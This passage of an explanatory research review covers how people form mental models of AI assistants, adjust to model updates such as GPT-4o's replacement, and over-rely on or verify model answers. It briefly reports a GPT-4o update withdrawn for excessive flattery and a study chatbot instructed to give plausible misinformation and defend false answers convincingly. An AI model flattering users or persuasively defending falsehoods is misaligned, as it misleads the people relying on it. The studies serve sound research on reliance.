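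People steadily brought new kinds of requests, about two for every three conversations. But after about five conversations, the average regular user had two to four ways of asking and rarely added another. They also tended to keep using words from those early conversations. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such words and phrases, later use was roughly 6 to 49 times as likely among people who had used them early.

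Some of this is personality, since polite people write "please" both early and late. Zhu and colleagues used a statistical model to account for such differences and still found a strong link between early and later phrasing. For comparison, the letter "b", whose use is unrelated to how someone approaches a chatbot, was only 2.2 times as likely to appear later if it had appeared early.

Zhu and colleagues then selected 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and chose to try GPT-4 when it became available. Just before switching, each person phrased their messages in much the same way from one to the next. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last ones to GPT-3.5 about as much as a new user's early messages differ from one another. The researchers conclude that a new model can lead people to explore again.

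The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it measures the variety in phrasing within one short period against the difference between two periods. Anyone whose phrasing drifts slowly would show a larger difference between periods even without a new model. People also chose when to switch models, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task, which would tend to change their phrasing too.

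Researchers would learn little about mental models from even a clean result. When Ruth discovered the problem with restated figures, she kept writing "summarize this report" the same way but started opening the footnotes, which no chat log records. Someone else may drop "please" out of haste and still expect exactly the same answers. And people who explore a new version may still reach the wrong conclusions about it. Researchers can see from phrasing that habits form early and can loosen, but to find out what people expect, they have to ask them to make predictions.

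The logs contain one clue about agreement among users. With long experience of the same model, each person's phrasing became more consistent, but different people's phrasing didn't become more alike.

People also seem to carry old expectations into new situations. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who finished one task expecting 10 points more from an AI system began the next, unrelated task expecting 3 to 4 points more. The study changed the task, not the model version, so this evidence is only suggestive. But people would probably carry over at least as much when the task stays the same and nobody tells them the model has changed. The 246 people in the chat logs, by contrast, knew they were trying a different model.

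### The replacement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI described the new model as more capable and less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree). Many users were angry. According to Zhu and colleagues, people found that their usual ways of prompting worked less well, and some had lost what they regarded as a companion. Users had valued GPT-4o's warm, effusive style for emotional support, so reducing the flattery removed something they wanted. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

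Only the first complaint is clearly about mental models. People who had learned how to get good results from GPT-4o found that their knowledge no longer applied. The loss of a companion doesn't show that a user's mental model was wrong, because someone could predict GPT-5's answers perfectly and still miss the old ones. Complaints also come from the people who mind most, so they don't show how many ChatGPT users had wrong expectations after the update, or for how long.

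Vendors write release notes about the model in general, but users need to know how an update will affect their own cases. OpenAI's notes for an earlier update to GPT-4o, in April 2025, described subtle changes that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The company withdrew that update within days because it had made the model far too flattering. Nobody could have predicted the flattery from the notes, and OpenAI evidently hadn't predicted it either.

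Accurate notes can also leave out what a user needs. A note describing the Qwen update as "2.8 points more accurate" would be true, but a lawyer who relied on it would expect better answers about law and get worse ones. A more useful note would list the kinds of cases the old version handled and the new one doesn't. For Ruth, it would have to mention restated figures in footnotes, which the vendor has probably never tested.

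### Testing versions when users adjust

Vendors often compare two versions of a model by giving both the same prompts, but people may ask the new version for different things. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show how much this can matter.

Two groups of 100 people ask for help with a routine work email, one using the old version of a model and the other using the new one. Both versions write a usable draft 90% of the time, but 10% of the old version's drafts are excellent, compared with 80% of the new version's. People who get an excellent draft then ask for a difficult email, such as one that raises a concern about the team's direction. People who get a merely usable draft ask for another routine one, and the rest give up. The old version succeeds on 30% of difficult emails and the new one on 70%.

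In the second round, the old version gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and succeeds with 83% of them. The new version gets 10 routine requests and 80 difficult ones, and succeeds with 72%. A live experiment that counted usable drafts would favour the old version, although the new one is at least as good at both kinds of email. The total would also hide the main benefit of the update, which is that the new version produces 56 usable drafts of difficult emails, compared with three from the old one.

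Li separates the two causes. The new version would have scored 4.4 points higher than the old one on the requests that the old one received. The shift towards harder requests lowers its score by 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 points behind (the figures are rounded). A test on fixed prompts measures only the first effect, while a live experiment measures the sum of both. Deployed performance, as Vafa and colleagues define it, can also fall when users shift towards harder requests.

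When users have adjusted to an older version's weaknesses, both kinds of test can miss an improvement. If Piet has stopped giving the agent bankruptcy cases, a test on the firm's past requests won't show that the new version handles bankruptcy cases well, and neither will a live trial unless he happens to try one.

Li's paper is theoretical and assumes, rather than measures, how people adjust. Neither kind of test measures whether users can still predict the model. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people for predictions before and after an update, and compare people who were told about the update with people who weren't. The Marvin experiment comes closest, but it measured what players had learned only indirectly, through what they accepted, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent study with a language model.

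### Stability or faster improvement

How much an update costs a user depends largely on how fast she relearns. Ruth was saving €3,200 per 1,000 reports before the update and saves €2,000 after it. If she learned the new version's mistakes perfectly, she would save €3,600. Suppose this takes her 1,000 reports, during which her habits don't change. She loses €1,200 in that time and then gains €400 per 1,000 reports, so she needs another 3,000 reports to break even. At a firm that handles 1,000 reports a year, she would break even after four years, and the vendor will have replaced the version several times by then. If she relearned within 100 reports, she would break even in less than five months.

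A large enough improvement can outweigh the loss of what a user knew about the old version. With these costs, anyone who accepts every figure from a version that is more than 96% accurate saves more than Ruth did with the old version, even though she knew exactly when it was wrong. The case for stability is therefore strongest when updates are frequent and each brings only a small gain. Echterhoff and colleagues also found the most broken answers in updates with small gains. The case is also strong where a single mistake costs far more than €16.

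There are good reasons not to hold updates back. Some old behaviour, such as flattery, should disappear. Training a new version to agree with the old one may preserve the old one's biases along with its successes, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge but did not study. Most users also have less to lose from an update than Ruth does. Evidence that people predict language models badly suggests that few users know a version's mistakes well, and someone who accepts nearly everything a model says benefits from a more accurate version straight away.

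Vendors can reduce the harm without slowing their updates by announcing each change and keeping the old version available for a few months. The firm could then run both versions on the 200 old reports whose figures it has already checked. The old version read 160 of these correctly. With a compatibility score of 0.925, the new version would misread about 12 of those 160, and Ruth could read the 12 in an afternoon and look for what they have in common. The test would catch common problems but would probably miss rare ones. If the new version misread one in 500 of the reports that the old version read correctly, there would be a 73% chance that none of the 160 would be affected.

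## When an accurate picture produces well-placed reliance

Ruth's knowledge of the agent is useful only if it changes what she does with its drafts. The argument that an accurate mental model leads to well-placed reliance depends on three claims:

1. Her mental model lets her tell the agent's good outputs from its bad ones.
2. She acts on that knowledge while she works.
3. When the agent is probably wrong, she has something better to do than accept its answer.

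The argument fails if any of these is false, and each of them is false in some of the experiments below.

### When to accept an answer

With the payoffs from the game with Marvin (4 cents gained for accepting a right verdict, 16 lost for a wrong one, nothing for doing the work oneself), accepting a verdict that has a chance *p* of being right earns an average of

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16.

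This is above zero only when *p* is above 0.8, so 0.8 is the threshold for accepting. The table shows the results of this rule for Ann, Ben and Cho, whose beliefs about five kinds of task differed in accuracy.

| Kind of task | True rate | Average result of accepting (cents) | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | +3 | Ann, Ben, Cho |
| 2 | 0.90 | +2 | Ann, Ben, Cho |
| 3 | 0.60 | −4 | Ann, Ben |
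| 4 | 0.30 | −10 | Ben |
| 5 | 0.70 | −2 | Ann, Ben |

With one task of each kind, Ann expects to gain 8 cents but loses 1 cent on average. Ben expects to gain 10 cents but loses 11. Cho expects to gain 4 cents and gains 5.

All three follow the rule correctly, given what they believe. Ann and Ben are about right on the first two kinds of task, so they don't trust the model too much on every kind. Ann loses money because she is wrong about the third and fifth kinds, and Ben because he is wrong about three kinds. A warning that made Ann cautious about everything could cost her the 5 cents she gains on the first two, whereas correcting her beliefs about the third and fifth would earn her 6 cents more.

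Some errors in a person's estimates don't change what she earns. Ann's worst estimate is for the fourth kind of task, where she expects a success rate of 70% and the true rate is 30%, but both figures are below the threshold, so she does the work herself either way. Cho, whose errors are small, also earns as much as someone who knew the true rates. But a person who estimated the success rate on the second kind of task at 78% instead of 90% would turn down answers worth 2 cents each. To judge whether a mental model is good enough for the job, researchers should therefore check which side of the threshold each belief falls on, as well as the average error.

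### Telling good answers from bad

Ruth also sees the agent's answer, and she might judge whether it is right from how the agent explains it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can do this. Each of 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

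The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which participants couldn't see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

They then compared people's confidence with the model's in two ways. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculated

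Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) · |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k* and *N* is the total. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error on this measure and the model's. To measure discrimination, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The discrimination gap is again the difference between people and model, and guessing would score 0.5.

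Both gaps were large. The models' discrimination scores were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. People's confidence in GPT-3.5 was off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they overestimated its accuracy.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions so that low and high model confidence were about equally common, which left the models right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone used to a model that is right 80% of the time would look overconfident on such a set even if they read every explanation correctly. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the poor discrimination, which doesn't depend on how accurate people think a model is overall.

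People need discrimination to gain anything from a model like this. Suppose Piet gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right and 20 answers a 60% chance, and 18 of the first group and 10 of the second are right. His calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.22. Under the game's payoffs, he accepts the first 30 answers and loses 120 cents. If he learned that his "90%" means 60%, he would accept none of them and lose nothing. Better calibration would stop his losses, but to earn money he has to find a group of answers that are right more than 80% of the time.

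In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People believed an answer more when the wording was surer, which is reasonable if surer answers are more often right. They also believed longer explanations more, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

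Part of the problem may come from training. Developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but didn't test it.

They tested whether people judge better when a model's wording matches its confidence. They kept only the responses where an unsure explanation happened to accompany low model confidence, or a sure one high confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This is a simulation, since no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The benefit might be larger in practice, because people could learn that the wording was worth paying attention to.

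### Knowing how an assistant works

Research on pilots and drivers suggests that people who understand a system better also supervise it better. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with an assistant that suggests sentences while people write. The 48 participants, who knew little about such tools, watched a video on how to use it. For half of them, the video also explained how it works, for example that a language model generates suggestions and the program filters them before showing five. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

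People who saw the longer video learned more about how the assistant works. But their letters contained more errors per word (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations), and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They also tended to find the assistant easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest the explanation may have made these participants trust the assistant too much. The researchers offer this only as one interpretation, since people in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions.

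The result may not hold up. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, with errors in 11% of the suggestions that better-informed people accepted and 22% of those that the others accepted. In the main study, 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, and this difference could account for some of the errors in the letters. The researchers found no sign that native language affected which suggestions people accepted, but they don't report the same check for the finished letters.

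Even if this result were solid, it wouldn't show that an accurate picture of a system's errors is useless, because the longer video taught people how the assistant produces suggestions, not where it goes wrong. The program chose the faulty suggestions at random, so nobody could have predicted which two to avoid, however much they knew about it. People could catch the mistakes only by reading carefully. But the study gives a firm reason to doubt that a lecture on neural networks would make Ruth read the agent's drafts more closely.

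### Measuring reliance in a conversation

Rismani and colleagues planted the mistakes, so they could count the ones people accepted. In everyday use, it can be hard to tell whether someone relied on a language model at all.

Most earlier experiments gave people one piece of advice about one question. The simplest measure is agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the advice, but this includes cases where the person would have given that answer anyway. To avoid this, researchers can ask for an answer before and after the advice and count how often people switch to it. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the weight of advice:

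(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If Halim puts a company's debt at €2.0 million, the agent says €3.0 million and he settles on €2.8 million, the weight is 0.8.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why these measures fail with language models. Halim usually has no first estimate because he asks the agent before forming one. He may exchange a dozen messages with it, reject its debt figure and still adopt its view of which risks matter. If he asks for career advice, there may be no correct answer to compare his decision with.

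One proposal is to record how much of a model's text people keep, how its influence changes from message to message, and whether people open its sources. These records would add detail, but they wouldn't show whether someone should have relied on the model. For example, a person might keep every word of a draft because they have checked it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its results, so that a person over-relies if she uses the model and doesn't achieve what she wanted. This makes sense for tasks with no correct answer, but it counts bad luck as bad judgement. Cho is right to accept answers to the first kind of task, even though one in 20 will be wrong. The usual definition of over-reliance, acting on a wrong output, has the same problem. To separate poor decisions from unlucky ones, researchers need to know how often the model is right in similar cases.

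Some researchers look for signs of over-reliance in how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to rank items for survival, summarize an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible misinformation, such as false admission prices. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, and a program grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity.

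In the trip-planning task, people who ended up with more misinformation typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with less did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. People who relied less on the chatbot tended to read the task carefully at the start. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer, then worked through the ranking on their own, while people who relied more went back to the chatbot for each item.

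These patterns are correlations, and one of them comes partly from how the trip-planning score is calculated. The score counts how much misinformation people kept, so anyone who pastes more of the chatbot's text will tend to score higher, whatever they were thinking. The patterns also differed between tasks, so a warning system based on them would need testing on new people and new kinds of work.

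In the ranking task, only nine people paused for a long time, wrote to the chatbot as if they had doubts, and then accepted what it said. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its false ranking with convincing reasons, so asking it was bound to make matters worse. If Piet suspects a figure is wrong and asks the agent whether it is sure, he has noticed the problem but hasn't checked the figure.

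### Doubting an answer without checking it

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish scepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision), which studies often treat as one thing. Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. So when a warning doesn't change reliance, researchers usually can't tell whether people ignored it or believed it and carried on as before.

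General warnings had weak and mixed effects. Telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another study, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of specific false claims. Blanchard and colleagues think telling people where a system tends to fail is more promising. Ann's losses on two kinds of task suggest that such information can correct the beliefs that cost people money without making them reject good answers.

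People may also skip a check because it isn't worth the effort. With the insurance firm's payoffs (€4 saved for a right figure, €16 lost for a wrong one), a check that catches a share *q* of the agent's mistakes and costs *c* in time beats simply accepting when

16*q*(1 − *p*) > *c*.

When the agent reads a type of report correctly 95% of the time, even a perfect check is worth only €0.80. Ruth is right to skip the check if it takes her ten minutes, but she should do it if the agent links each figure to its place in the annual report and checking takes a few seconds.

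Earlier research supports this account. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations stop people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the system. Other explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Making checking more rewarding can also reduce over-reliance, according to the summary of earlier research in *Is That Clear?* But Ruth may skip checks that the firm would want her to make, because she spends the ten minutes today and the firm loses the €16 months later.

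*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in interviews with 36 graduate students. All but one used language models, and 35 mentioned made-up answers as a risk. To justify using the models anyway, 29 cited efficiency, and 33 said they used them only for suitable tasks, such as tedious work where mistakes matter little. One student normally refused to brainstorm with a model but did so once when exhausted and out of time.

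Some students also treated the model partly as a person. One called it "just a mathematical framework" that couldn't be trusted, but thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it. Viana and colleagues suggest that people who think of a model this way may forgive its mistakes as they would a colleague's, and so keep relying on it. This is plausible, but the interviews can't show whether these students checked less than the others.

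Many students did act on what they knew. Thirty-one said they verified answers outside the model, and 22 had stopped using it for particular tasks after it failed. One stopped asking it for research papers because sorting out the fake ones took as long as searching without the model. These are self-reports, and a student who says she verifies answers may check only one in ten. Still, they suggest that people who know about a model's errors don't generally ignore them. Some people who seem careless may have sensibly decided that certain mistakes aren't worth finding.

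### Making people stop and think

If people have useful knowledge but don't apply it, a program could make them pause before they accept an answer. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. It might hide the AI system's answer until people have given their own, or prompt them to explain why the answer could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, though people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

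Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on longer work. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before reviewing them, one group answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed. Another considered what would happen if an important step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

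People who had looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who had answered what-if questions accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who had answered no questions. The researchers conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But given these results, those questions may only have been better than what-if questions, which may not reduce over-reliance at all.

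A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. As printed, the odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people who answered no questions. But the printed results also exactly reverse the order of the four groups, and they show faulty drafts as easier to judge than sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw figures. Perhaps the researchers counted wrong judgements but described them as right ones. If so, the questions about assumptions did help. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

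Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, even though people who answered them did worst. A firm that chooses prompts by asking staff which ones they like could therefore pick the least effective ones.

Prompts like these may also suit some work better than others. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), researchers have mostly tested ways to reduce over-reliance in decisions with right and wrong choices, whereas people who write with a model want to work without interruption. If the insurance firm showed Ruth a question before every figure, she would soon click through without reading. It could instead ask her to confirm the original source only when a report contains restated figures, which would remind her of what she knows when she needs it.

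### Knowing one's own abilities

Even someone who recognizes a doubtful answer and stops to think may not be able to improve on it. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose their own answers after reading a model's, and kept the model's answer 82% of the time. The models were right about half the time overall, but only 39% of the time on the questions where participants changed the answer, so participants had picked out some of the weaker answers. Their replacements were right 33% of the time.

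When the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. This test was close to a worst case, because the questions came from specialized exams on which untrained people do little better than chance. The result may also help explain why lessons about GPT-3.5 improved people's predictions in one experiment while similar lessons didn't improve accuracy in another.

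The threshold of 0.8 assumes that people who do the work themselves always get it right. Suppose instead that a person is right with probability *r* and spends time worth *t* cents. Doing the work then earns an average of 20*r* − 16 − *t*, so she should accept the model's answer when

*p* > *r* − *t*/20.

The original threshold applies when *r* is 1 and *t* is 4. It falls to 0.65 for someone who takes just as long but is right only 85% of the time. If she believes she is never wrong, she will reject answers that are better than her own, no matter how well she knows the model.

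Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, treat this knowledge as a separate mental model from a person's understanding of the subject and of how the AI system processes information. They call it "complementarity-awareness", meaning a grasp of where the person's abilities and the system's make up for each other's weaknesses. They propose that people develop it through feedback on performance. That would require Ruth to find out how often she is right and how often the agent is, and few firms track both. They have not tested their theoretical framework.

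People's ratings of their own knowledge may not show how well they can judge a model's answers. In Steyvers and colleagues' data for GPT-3.5, participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had a discrimination score of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and there was no good evidence of a real difference.

People's abilities can also decline as they use a model, so someone may have an accurate picture of the model but an outdated one of their own skills. A student whom Viana and colleagues interviewed had relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming until she forgot how to set up a basic table of data. She later found that the model had added a function that generated the results she was likely to want. She noticed that she had lost the skill only when the model failed and she needed it.

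A team member can also pass the work to a colleague. Suppose the agent reads 60% of bankruptcy cases correctly, Piet reads 70% and Ruth reads 95%, and reading one takes €4 worth of either person's time. With the firm's payoffs, accepting the agent's figure loses €4 on average, Piet's own reading loses €6 and Ruth's loses €1. All three lose money because these cases are hard, but somebody has to read them. If Piet knows the agent's success rate exactly but thinks he is as good as Ruth, he will read the case himself and cost the firm €2 more than if he had accepted the agent's figure. If he knows how he compares with Ruth, he will give her the case.
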